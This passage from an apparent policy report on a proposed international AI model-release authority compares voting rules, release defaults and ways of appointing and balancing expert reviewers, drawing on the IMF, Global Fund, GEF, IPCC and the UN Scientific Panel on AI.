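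Consensus favours small states in principle, because an objection from Malawi stops a decision as surely as one from China. But a government that depends on a host state for aid or computing power could lose that support by objecting. Consensus would also let a host state block any ruling against its own developers. It is least workable when members have no other way to decide. The parties to the UN climate convention, for example, have never agreed on a voting rule, so they can't resolve an objection by voting.

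The GEF (2024) lets any council member require a formal vote if all practicable efforts at consensus fail, but the vote takes place only at the meeting after the one at which members receive the written motion. The council normally meets every six months. Such a delay would frustrate a company waiting to publish a model, but it would do less harm if the company could offer hosted access in the meantime. The delay would also give a delegate who shares a seat with ten other countries time to consult them.

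### Double majorities

A double majority requires enough support in each of two groups, or on each of two measures. If the Global Fund's board can't reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of those present in each half of the board, donors and implementers. When everyone attends, that means seven of the ten members in each half, so four members of either half can block a motion.

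No single donor can block a decision by the Global Fund's board. In February 2026 the board set aside $260 million for centrally chosen priorities that it calls catalytic investments. Djoko Kamgain (2026) reports in *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting*, citing unnamed sources, that the United States did not support the decision. The United States would have needed three allies in the donors' half of the board to stop it. It could still reduce its future contributions, and other donors will have had that in mind.

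The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an Executive Committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the other parties to the Montreal Protocol. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, under UNEP's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee*. If all 14 members vote, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, the purpose is to ensure that neither donors nor recipients dominate the fund.

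On a 24-member board with two halves of 12, the Global Fund's rule would require eight votes from each half, so five members of one half could block a decision. The Multilateral Fund's rule would require 16 votes in all, with at least seven from each half, so it would take six members of one half to block a decision. That makes deadlock a little less likely and still protects both sides.

To pass a formal vote at the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a proposal needs the support of 60% of participating countries, and of countries that have given 60% of all contributions since the facility began. Developing countries and donors could therefore each block a proposal that the other group wanted. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) explains that the rule dates from 1994, when developing countries' calls for more democratic decisions led to a restructuring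 of the facility. Before that, votes were based on each country's share of the World Bank's capital. Because contributions are cumulative, an old donor keeps much of its influence after it stops paying, while a new donor needs years to catch up.

The GEF's system also deals with dissent inside constituencies. The GEF's 32 council members represent groups of countries, but in a formal vote a member can cast each country's vote separately. In the earlier example, 24 of 77 countries passed a proposal through their constituencies. Under the GEF's method they would count as 31% of the countries, and the proposal would fail. A release authority with shared seats could adopt this part of the system without counting financial contributions.

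### Votes weighted by money or by companies

In a weighted vote, some members have more votes than others. Each IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its financial quota. The basic votes make up 5.502% of the total, or about 0.03% for each of the 191 members.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, puts the American share at 16.49%. Most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan programme, need half of the votes, so the United States can lose them. But major policy decisions need 85%, and the other members together have only 83.51%.

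That veto has delayed reforms that would give developing countries more say. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give more weight to economies such as Brazil, China and Mexico, and so reduce the relative influence of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts of the reforms needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The US Congress did not approve them until December 2015, five years after the governors' agreement, and the amendment reforming the board took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF.

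Civil-society groups have asked for double majorities at the IMF and the World Bank, so that major decisions would need a majority of member states as well as a majority of votes by financial share (Bretton Woods Project, 2020). This would stop a few rich countries from imposing a decision. But the rule for approving the 2010 reforms already counted members as well as votes, and the United States could still block them because the threshold for votes was 85%. A double majority helps developing countries pass a decision only if both thresholds are low enough.

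The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, would base votes partly on AI companies. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes a forum for the G20 countries, any other state where a company with more than a certain amount of computing power has its headquarters, and the companies themselves. The forum would agree on standards for national regulators to apply. It would have no treaty and would not rule on releases.

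Under SCSP's "double-weighted" voting system, states would have twice as many votes in total as companies. Each state's share would be proportional to the number of qualifying companies in its jurisdiction, with at least one vote per state. Despite its name, the system would not require separate majorities of states and companies to pass a proposal.

Suppose the member states are the 19 countries in the G20 plus the United Arab Emirates, and 15 companies qualify: eight American, four Chinese, and one each from Canada, France and the Emirates. The companies have 15 votes, so the states have 30. The United States gets eight, China four, and the other 18 states one each. The United States and its companies together have 16 of the 45 votes, or 36%. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa have four votes between them, half as many as the American companies alone, and Malawi, which isn't a member,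 has none.

This system would also create bad incentives, because a state could gain votes by attracting another developer and a company might gain one by splitting in two. SCSP would make the states' votes outweigh the companies' to protect the public interest, but a host state and its companies will often want the same result. The system is easier to defend for voluntary standards than for rulings on releases, because a government could decline to apply a standard it disliked but could not undo a release.

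### One disagreement under four rules

The example below applies four voting rules to the same disagreement. The board has 24 members: eight host states, including China, four other developed countries and 12 developing countries. A company wants to publish a model, and the board must reach the required majority either to allow the release or to bar it.

In the weighted vote, the two leading hosts each have 30% of the votes, the other six hosts 4% each, and the remaining 16 members 1% each. These weights are invented, and they favour the hosts far more than the IMF's weights favour the United States. Ten developing countries, two other developed countries and one of the smaller hosts want to allow the release, and all the other members want to bar it.

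| Rule | Support for release | Support for a bar | Result | Smallest blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: 13 votes | 13 | 11 | Release approved | 12 members |
| Two-thirds majority: 16 votes | 13 | 11 | No decision | 9 members |
| Double majority: 8 of the 12 developing countries and 8 of the 12 others | 10 developing, 3 others | 2 developing, 9 others | No decision | 5 members of one half |
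| Weighted vote: 75% | 16% | 84% | Release barred | 1 leading host |

The two-thirds and double majorities give the same result here, but they protect different members. With a two-thirds majority, the 12 developing countries and the four other developed countries could pass a ruling without any host state. A double majority would require at least four hosts to agree, because their half has only four other members. It would also prevent the hosts and their allies from passing a ruling that most developing countries oppose.

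Under the weighted vote, the 12 developing countries would hold half the seats but have almost no power over the result. Together they would have 12% of the vote, which is not enough to pass or block anything. Blocking takes more than 25%. Even with the four other developed countries they would have only 16%, so they would also need at least three of the smaller hosts to block a decision.

### Measuring voting power

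A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf pointed out that three of the six members of a county board in New York could never change a result with their votes, because any two of the other three had a majority.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive. The calculation covers every combination of members that can pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if switching its vote from yes to no would defeat the proposal. A member's power is its share of all such decisive switches.

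With 24 members there are nearly 17 million combinations, so it's easier to begin with five players. The two leading hosts vote separately, and the other hosts, the other developed countries and the developing countries each vote as a bloc. Under the weighted rule, each leading host has 30% of the votes, the other hosts have 24%, the other developed countries have 4% and the developing countries have 12%. Five combinations of these players reach 75%.

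| Winning combination | Votes | Whose switch would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | Each leading host |
| Both leading hosts, other hosts, developing countries | 96% | Each leading host; other hosts |
| Both leading hosts, other hosts, other developed countries | 88% | Each leading host; other hosts |
| Both leading hosts, other hosts | 84% | Each leading host; other hosts |
| Both leading hosts, other developed countries, developing countries | 76% | Every member of the combination |

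Each leading host is decisive five times, the other hosts three times, and the other developed countries and the developing countries once each, for a total of 15. Each leading host therefore has 5/15, or one-third, of the power, the other hosts have one-fifth, and the last two blocs have one-fifteenth each. The 12 developing countries have three times as many votes as the four other developed countries but the same power, because both blocs are decisive only in the last combination.

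The same method gives very different results for the other rules. The bottom row shows how often neither side wins across all 32 possible ways of dividing the five players between supporters and opponents of a release.

| | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Double majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each leading host | 5% | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| Other hosts | 5% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
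| Other developed countries | 5% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Developing countries | 79% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Divisions with no decision, out of 32 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 22 |

A simple majority would strongly favor developing countries if they always voted together. A bloc of 12 would need only one more vote, while the other members couldn't reach 13 without its support. But in the example above, the 12 governments split ten to two. A country that expects to run a published model in its hospitals may disagree with one that expects the model to bring mostly fraud. Voting as a bloc is difficult even for close allies. The members of the European Union have enough IMF votes to block a major decision only if they all vote the same way.

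If every member votes independently and all combinations of votes are equally likely, each of the 24 members has the same power under the first three rules, so developing countries hold 50% between them. Under the weighted vote, their combined share rises from about 7% to 10.5%, and each leading host still has nearly 33%. Developing countries are therefore weak under the weighted vote whether or not they vote together, but they appear dominant under a simple majority only if they do.

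The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic. If the United States and China usually disagreed, the weighted vote would seldom produce a ruling. Even if all 32 combinations were equally likely, the five players would reach no decision in 22 of them under either the weighted vote or the double majority, and the default rule would settle those cases.

### Who gains from each default

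If the default is no release, a developer needs the board's approval to publish a model, and a blocking minority can stop publication. If the default is release, the developer can publish unless the board votes for a ban, which the same minority can block.

In the example, the board reached no decision under either the two-thirds or the double-majority rule. With the same votes, the model would stay unpublished under the first default and become public under the second.

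A double majority with a default of no release would let any five developing countries stop a release they considered reckless. But five members from the other half of the board could also block a release merely to protect their companies' hosted models from a free competitor.

A default of release would reverse these powers. Five developing countries that wanted a published model could prevent a ban on it. Five host states that wanted to protect their companies could do the same, even if all 12 developing countries wanted the ban.

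The choice of default would matter even more under the weighted vote, because either leading host could block a decision alone. If the default were no release, the United States could keep any Alibaba model unpublished, and China could do the same to any American model. If the default were release, each could block any ban on its own companies, so the authority could restrain only developers that neither country wanted to defend.

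The effect of a deadlock would also depend on the proposed authority's tasks. If it only heard appeals, a tied board would normally leave the national regulator's decision in place. That regulator would usually be the host state's, so a deadlock would favour the host government whether it had allowed or refused the release. If the authority only set thresholds, a deadlock would leave in force the old threshold, which might no longer suit newer models.

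The Global Fund already has an unequal default for some decisions, which makes it harder to commit money than to withhold it. Its board can act without a vote by giving members a chance to object. A motion normally passes unless four members of one half of the board object, but a motion not to fund something passes unless four members of each half object. Stopping a grant therefore takes at least four objections, while stopping a refusal takes at least eight.

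A release authority could apply the same idea to publication. On the 24-member board, five objections in either half would stop a release, while a bar on release would fail only with five objections in each half. In the example, the release fails because nine members outside the developing countries' half object to it. The bar stands because only three members of that half object to it, although ten developing countries do.

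Members' silence should never be enough to approve a release. The GEF gives council members at least two weeks to respond to a proposal between meetings, and if money is involved it needs replies from two-thirds of them. Even so, a few governments may miss the message or lack the staff to study it. A board could reasonably treat silence as consent to extend a testing period, because it could correct that decision later.

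### Weighing the defaults when a release is permanent

There is a strong case for keeping a model unpublished while the board disagrees, because nobody can recall published weights. But waiting also has drawbacks, so the permanence of publication is not enough on its own to decide whether to wait.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of publishing the model, *T* the number of months before a newer model replaces it, *p* the chance that it is dangerous, and *H* the harm if it is. Publishing immediately is worth, on average:

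b × T − p × H

Suppose that the board could instead wait *w* months and learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish only a safe model, which is worth on average:

(1 − p) × b × (T − w)

Waiting is better if the second amount is larger, which is the case when:

p × H > b × [p × T + (1 − p) × w]

If the model would be useful for 24 months and has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a six-month wait is better only if the harm would exceed 318 months of benefit, or about 26 years' worth. If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to four years' worth. The harm from an engineered epidemic could easily exceed both thresholds, while a modest increase in online fraud might not reach even the lower one.

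The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes an evaluation gives certainty, which none does. Waiting also achieves less if a developer outside the treaty is about to publish a similar model. The average doesn't show who benefits and who suffers. Since poor countries stand to lose from both kinds of mistake, their governments could reasonably prefer either default.

The best arrangement probably sets different defaults for models below and above a capability threshold. Developers could release a model below the threshold unless the board blocked it, so a few members could not hold up harmless releases. For a model above the threshold, they would need the board's approval first. The threshold should cover only very severe harms, since only these justify a long wait.

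Even then, the board can reverse a refusal only if it can agree to do so. In the example, ten developing countries want a release that nine of the other 12 members oppose. If the objectors never change their minds, a default meant to allow time for testing becomes a permanent ban.

The Global Fund has a way out of deadlock for one decision, the choice of its executive director. Its normal rule requires two-thirds of each half. If the last remaining candidate falls short, the requirement drops in stages, as the Global Fund (2026) set out for its board in February:

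| Stage | Requirement | Votes needed if all 20 take part |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | Two-thirds of each half | 7 in each half |
| First reduction | Two-thirds of the whole board and a majority of each half | 14, with at least 6 in each half |
| Second reduction | Two-thirds of the whole board | 14 |
| Last resort | A majority of the whole board | 11 |

The board approved these stages in 2017, before it knew which candidates they would help, which is a good practice to copy. The last stage is less suitable for a release authority. The fund needs a director, so almost any choice may be better than a long vacancy, but a release authority does not need to publish any particular model. If the requirement eventually fell to 13 votes, any 13 supporters could wait for that stage instead of compromising.

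A release authority could make a smaller reduction in the number of votes required. Approval might at first require eight votes in each half of the board, then seven in each half once the developer had hosted the model for six months without a serious incident. Six members of one half, rather than five, would then have to object to block publication. The board should also have to vote again at fixed intervals, with each side giving written reasons, so that a refusal could not continue merely because nobody put it back on the agenda.

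In the example, the supporters would still need four more votes from outside the developing countries. They might gain these votes by bargaining over tests or hosted access. They could also argue that the model was below the threshold. If it was, the other default would apply, and the objectors would need enough votes for a ban. The evaluators' finding on the threshold would therefore determine which side had to win the vote.

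## Appointing experts: the IPCC and the UN scientific panel on AI

If the evaluators' finding can determine which side has to win a vote, governments will want a say in choosing the evaluators. An appointment usually has four steps: nomination, selection, approval, and a check for conflicts of interest. Each step can favour rich countries, often unintentionally.

Nomination favours governments and universities whose staff watch for vacancies and help candidates apply. Selection probably matters most, because whoever draws up the shortlist decides what counts as expertise. A committee that counts papers at the leading machine-learning conferences will find few candidates in Dhaka, but it would find more if it also counted experience of protecting a national payment system. A political body then approves the choices. A powerful state can block individual critics if the body votes on each name,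 but it must defeat the whole list if the body votes on a single list. The conflict-of-interest check can remove an expert whom everyone else has accepted, so an AI developer that expects a hostile reviewer has good reason to use it.

Once experts are appointed, a chair or secretariat usually assigns them to chapters or cases, and can divide the work very unevenly even if the panel's membership is well balanced.

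### How the IPCC shares its posts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, assesses published climate research. It has spent more than three decades trying to bring developing countries into its work. The governments elect a 34-member Bureau, whose seats are divided among six regions, to oversee the reports.

| Region | Bureau seats |
|---|---|
| Europe | 8 |
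| Africa | 7 |
| Asia | 7 |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| South America | 4 |
| South-West Pacific | 4 |

The quotas are set by region, so a developing country such as Cuba competes with the United States for the same four seats. Separately, each working group customarily has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. For the current, seventh set of reports, governments elected co-chairs from France and China for the physical science, the Netherlands and Singapore for the effects of climate change, and the United States and Malaysia for ways to limit it. All three developing-country posts went to people from Asia, including one from Singapore, which is richer than most European countries.

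Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors for IPCC reports. The Bureau members responsible for each working group then choose among the nominees, considering expertise, region, gender, and the mix of newcomers and veterans. Governments don't vote on the authors, but they have a great deal of control over the result. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that government representatives must approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and that a full assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years.

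By the IPCC's own counts, the share of its authors and review editors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 37% for the fifth set of reports to 44% for the sixth and just over half for the seventh. Economies in transition are mostly former communist countries, so the share from developing countries alone is somewhat lower.

### Whether the authors shape the text

Earlier reports had a much narrower range of authors. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar counted authors by country in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (2011). They found that over 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author, while Europeans and North Americans made up more than three-quarters of the total. They also found that having authors was associated with higher income, a larger population, use of English and university education.

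Including more authors from developing countries may not widen the range of views as much as people had assumed, according to *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016). The study traced where contributors to the IPCC's fifth report on limiting climate change had studied and worked, and which of them had written papers together. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, and a small group wrote together regularly. The caution is fair, but experts trained abroad still know their own countries. A Kenyan economist with a doctorate from California, for example, may be the only panel member who has used a Kenyan payment system.

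Language and confidence affect who gets heard. For *Climate for Women in Climate Science* (2018), Gay-Antaki and Liverman asked women who had served as IPCC authors about their experience, and more than 100 replied. Some felt well treated and able to influence the reports. Others described obstacles related to their nationality, race, discipline or command of English, the language used for drafting. The replies are self-reports from women only, so they can't show how common these obstacles are among all authors from developing countries.

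The literature also limits representation, since IPCC authors assess what others have published. In a 2021 analysis for the website Carbon Brief, Ayesha Tandon looked at the 100 most-cited climate papers of the previous five years and found that fewer than 1% of their authors worked in Africa. An African IPCC author will therefore spend most of her time assessing work from elsewhere.

The IPCC doesn't pay its authors. A trust fund covers travel for those from developing countries but doesn't replace their salaries. Each working group has a co-chair from a developed country, and that country has usually hosted and paid for the group's support unit. In February 2025 the American government kept its co-chair, Katherine Calvin, from attending a meeting in China, and NASA ended its contract for her group's support unit. A release authority whose host states paid for the evaluators' staff would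 be open to the same kind of pressure.

These studies identify barriers to influence but don't measure how much influence authors from developing countries have had. None compares successive drafts to see whose changes were kept. A release authority could collect better evidence from the start by recording who proposed each test and whether the team ran it.

### How the UN chose its panel on AI

The UN has already appointed a global body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly also created an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss the findings. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), includes the development of open AI models among the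 Dialogue's topics.

Governments disagreed about who should choose the members. The May 2025 draft resolution gave the choice to a committee of 20, half of them nominated by states and elected, and half appointed by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The final version dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. This saved time, but it moved the most important step, choosing the candidates, from a committee in which states had half the places to UN officials.

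The negotiators added some limits on those officials. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists a ban on UN employees, a maximum of two members of any nationality, and stronger rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. A later draft, which the United Nations (2025) published in July, required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and to keep doing so if appointed. The adopted resolution also allows no more than two members from the same institution. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* objects that these caps may exclude world-class talent, which the next section discusses.

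The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Anyone could apply, so even a scientist unknown to her government had a chance. But the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the post as unpaid, which suits a professor with a secure salary better than a researcher who relies on short-term consultancies.

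Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the applications with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They had to weigh expertise, discipline, region, gender and level of technological development, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. About one applicant in 65 could be appointed, so the reviewers could have filled the panel many times over with qualified people. The criteria have no fixed weights, and outsiders can't tell how much a government's nomination helped.

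Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, as IISD (2026) reported. Eight days later the Assembly appointed all 40 for three years, over the objection of the United States. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) describes a narrower complaint from Ukraine, which supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

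The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could only abstain. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, joined the panel. He has been a managing director at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. Disclosure may be enough to deal with such a link on a panel that writes general reports. On a release authority, he could be judging a model made by his employer's competitor, and an Assembly vote on 40 names would be a very poor way to decide whether to allow that.

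### Who the 40 members are

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. This count by regional group uses the nationalities in the panel's first report (2026) and includes the two Americans in the Western group, where the United States stands for election.

| UN regional group | Panel members | States in the group |
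|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 53 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 23 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 28 |

The Western group has about one panel member for every two of its states, while the African group has one for every six or seven. If "developing" means belonging to the Group of 77, 17 of the panel's 40 members come from developing countries, or 19 with the two from China. Using an income ceiling instead would exclude the members from Chile, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but include the one from Mexico, and the one from Türkiye if that country fell below the ceiling, for a total of 14 or 15 without China. Only four members come from least developed countries: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda.

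Counting members by nationality overstates how many work in developing countries. At least four members from Group of 77 countries teach in North America: Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon University, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. They may well know the needs of those countries better than their North American colleagues do. But an authority that wanted reviewers who had to live with the effects of its rulings would need to consider where they work as well as their nationality.

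### What the panel's first report covered

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and children's safety; and governance. The Assembly's resolution excludes military uses. No government had to approve the text. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

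The panel recognised that publishing a model's weights gives up control over the model but makes users more independent. It also found that even developers who keep their weights private can't yet limit misuse well enough. It did not recommend for or against publishing, because its mandate rules out prescribing policy. It also could not say how far AI has increased the risk that a private group could cause a pandemic, which a release authority would want to know.

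The report discusses at length problems that a panel from a few rich countries might have overlooked. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards designed outside East Africa may miss scams that use the region's mobile money services. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides.

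The report's references offer a little support for crediting this to the panel's membership. The works it cites on neglected languages include a study of African languages led by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates, but also one by a team that includes Anna Korhonen, the Finnish member. Experts bring in the research they know, and a well-chosen expert from Finland may know the relevant research too. The case for regional balance is that it makes such knowledge less dependent on luck.

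### Government advisers and the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel also drew on an older and narrower process. The British government launched what became the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2023, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel, led the work. The UN panel's report cites the 2026 edition for some of its central claims, including that safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other.

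The older report gives governments an advisory role instead. For the first edition, thirty countries, the EU and the UN each had a representative on a panel, who could comment on drafts and record disagreement. Ireland's representative objected that the interim report's tone was too negative. According to Pouget and colleagues, however, most of these countries had high incomes, and the British government set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control.

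An adviser named by Kenya's government can tell the writers what Kenya's ministries worry about, which an independent Kenyan scientist might not know. She can also explain the findings at home to people who will have to act on them. But she has no vote, and a chair who disagrees with her can publish anyway. Members of the UN panel, by contrast, write the text together but have promised not to take instructions from any government.

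Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN write its reports jointly with governments, as the IPCC does, and leave fast, technically detailed work to a separate body. They argued that a purely scientific UN panel would not use the organisation's main strength, its ability to bring governments together. The UN chose scientific independence instead. Its panel produced a report within four months of first meeting, which would have been nearly impossible with governments approving every line, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

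### A proposal to combine independence with government approval

Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall tried to get both benefits from one institution. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), written during the UN negotiations, they proposed an advisory council of 40 states above an expert committee of 15 to 20 people. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

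Candidates for the expert committee would come forward through an open process. The Secretary-General would draw up a list and the council would approve it. No committee member could have direct ties to industry or government, though each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry. Separate councils for companies and civil society would advise the committee.

The working groups would publish drafts twice a year without waiting for governments. States would take part at the annual report stage, when the council could add footnotes recording dissent, change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the final text by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. If developing countries held half of the council's seats, they could protect a passage on language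 testing from deletion but would need seven more votes to add one.

This is a sensible compromise for an annual report. It prevents one government from holding up a sentence, as can happen at the IPCC, but still makes governments read and argue over the findings. The ban on ties to government needs careful wording, however, because most AI researchers in many developing countries work at public universities or state institutes. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian member of the UN panel, heads a department at the publicly funded Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. A strict reading of "direct ties" would exclude him, while a professor at a private American university that takes money from AI companies might be allowed. The rule should exclude people who take instructions from a government, regardless of who pays them.

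A release authority should not copy the council's power to amend. If two-thirds of a political body could change "the model crosses the threshold" to "the model approaches the threshold", they could decide the case while appearing only to edit a report. Governments should be free to disagree with the experts by voting for or against a release and giving their reasons, but the finding should stay as the experts wrote it.

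### When the advice concerns one model

An annual report can be vague where its authors disagree. Members of the UN panel broadly support its first report, but none had to endorse every point. A ruling on a model has to state disagreement clearly, because the board needs to know whether all five reviewers agreed that the model was safe or three outvoted two. Any dissenters should write their own opinion, and the board should receive it with the main finding.

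An authority would also have to act much faster than the UN, which appointed its panel 170 days after its resolution. That was fast by UN standards, but no developer would wait that long for its reviewers to be chosen. The authority would need a standing pool of experts, already approved and vetted, from which it could form a team within days.

Unpaid service would not work either. Suppose the authority reviews 20 models a year, each with a team of five working for six weeks. That is 600 weeks of work, or 15 weeks for each expert in a pool of 40, which is more than most professors could give on top of their jobs. Experts at rich universities might persuade their employers to release them, but a lecturer in Kampala with four courses to teach could not. The authority should pay reviewers directly and compensate their employers for the lost time.

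### Access to secret results

IPCC authors work from published research, and the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. A review team would depend on such data, such as unreleased weights, failed safety tests, and instructions that make the model do dangerous things. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

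Access rules could prevent some members of a balanced team from taking full part in a review. Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country. If those controls covered a model's weights, the American and British reviewers might be able to run the tests while an Iranian or Chinese colleague received only a summary. That colleague would still be on the team but could not check the others' work.

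Host states might also try to refuse particular reviewers. Governments can already reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones. A release treaty could require host states to grant every vetted reviewer the same access, at a secure site if necessary, and forbid a team from relying on evidence that any of its members could not examine. If the host state refused, the authority would treat the application as incomplete. That would work well if models could not be released without the authority's approval, but if release were allowed by default once a review deadline passed, the treaty would also need to pause the deadline so that the host state could not benefit from its own obstruction.

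### When a reviewer should step aside

The United Nations relies on members disclosing their interests to keep its AI panel independent. A member who discloses an interest can still act on it, so a review team would also need rules on recusal, meaning when a reviewer must step aside. Britain asked the UN panel to agree on how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. A release authority should have its recusal rules in place before its first case, since any rule it wrote during a case would look like an attempt to keep or remove a particular reviewer.

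Current employment by a developer is the easiest ground for excluding an expert. The UN panel includes Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. People with such experience are valuable on a panel that describes the whole field, but a Google employee on a review team would have a conflict of interest whether the model was Google's or a rival's. It would be simpler to keep developers' current employees out of the pool and call them as witnesses.

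Nationality is a harder question, and existing institutions treat it in opposite ways. The WTO bars citizens of the countries in a dispute from serving on its panel, unless the parties agree otherwise. The International Court of Justice lets judges sit in cases involving their own country, and allows a party without a judge of its nationality to appoint one. The WTO's approach suits a review team better, because usually only one host state is involved and the authority could hardly let every affected country add a reviewer.

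On a pool like the UN panel, barring the host state's citizens would remove only two people from the review of an American or a Chinese model. Barring its residents as well would do more damage to regional balance. For an American model, it would remove Heidari, Dieng and Ottley, three of the 17 members from Group of 77 countries. The reason to consider barring residents is that a foreign academic whose visa depends on the host government may be easier to intimidate than a citizen. On balance, a reviewer in that position should be allowed to withdraw without giving a reason, but the rules should not require her to.

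Developers and host states would use these rules tactically. A company could object to every reviewer known to favour strict tests, and each objection would delay the review. The authority could limit each side to one round of objections, raised within a few days. An ethics officer independent of both the board and the developer could decide them. When a reviewer steps aside, the replacement should come from the same region. Otherwise a party could change a team's regional balance by objecting to its members.

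### Balance in the pool or in every team

Review teams drawn from a balanced panel can still be unbalanced. If an authority drew teams of five at random from the UN panel's 40 members, about 5% of teams would have nobody from a Group of 77 country (excluding China), and 28% would have at most one such person. More than half would have nobody from a least developed country.

In practice, reviewers would be chosen for the skills each case needs rather than at random, which could make the imbalance worse. Suppose that 12 people in the pool can assess whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and two of them come from developing countries. If all five reviewers had to come from these 12, almost a third of the possible teams would include neither of the two, and only 15% would include both. Developing countries could hold half of the places in the pool and still have no reviewer on many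 of the most important cases.

The WTO addresses this problem by letting a developing country in a dispute with a developed one insist that at least one member of the panel come from a developing country. The rule applies to each panel of three, not just to the list from which the WTO chooses panellists. A model release would affect so many developing countries that one of them would nearly always make the request, so an authority might as well apply the rule to every case.

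But a strict quota could overwork scarce specialists. If every team needed two reviewers from developing countries and the pool had only two who specialised in pathogens, those two would have to work on every pathogen case. They would be easy to lobby, and a single recusal would leave the team short. The authority could reduce the overwork by filling other places on the team with people from developing countries, who could run the language tests or judge how an attack would affect poorer countries, while it trained more specialists in the scarcer fields. The next section covers whether such quotas reduce competence.

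A chair might then give those members the language tests and keep the central question for the others. The authority could require that at least two of the five reviewers in each case come from developing countries, and that all five either sign the finding on the threshold or dissent from it. It should also let every reviewer order tests from the authority's technical staff. A public-health specialist from Dhaka may not know how to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, but she can ask the staff to try it and report the results.

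## Whether broad representation costs technical competence

A public-health specialist from Dhaka can be a good reviewer if she has staff to run the tests she asks for. Critics could accept that and still object to a board on which half the governors come from countries with no frontier developer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulings on releases turn on technical facts.
2. Only a few countries have many people who can judge those facts.
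3. Giving seats to other countries therefore makes the board less competent.
4. So a broad board gains legitimacy at the price of more mistakes.

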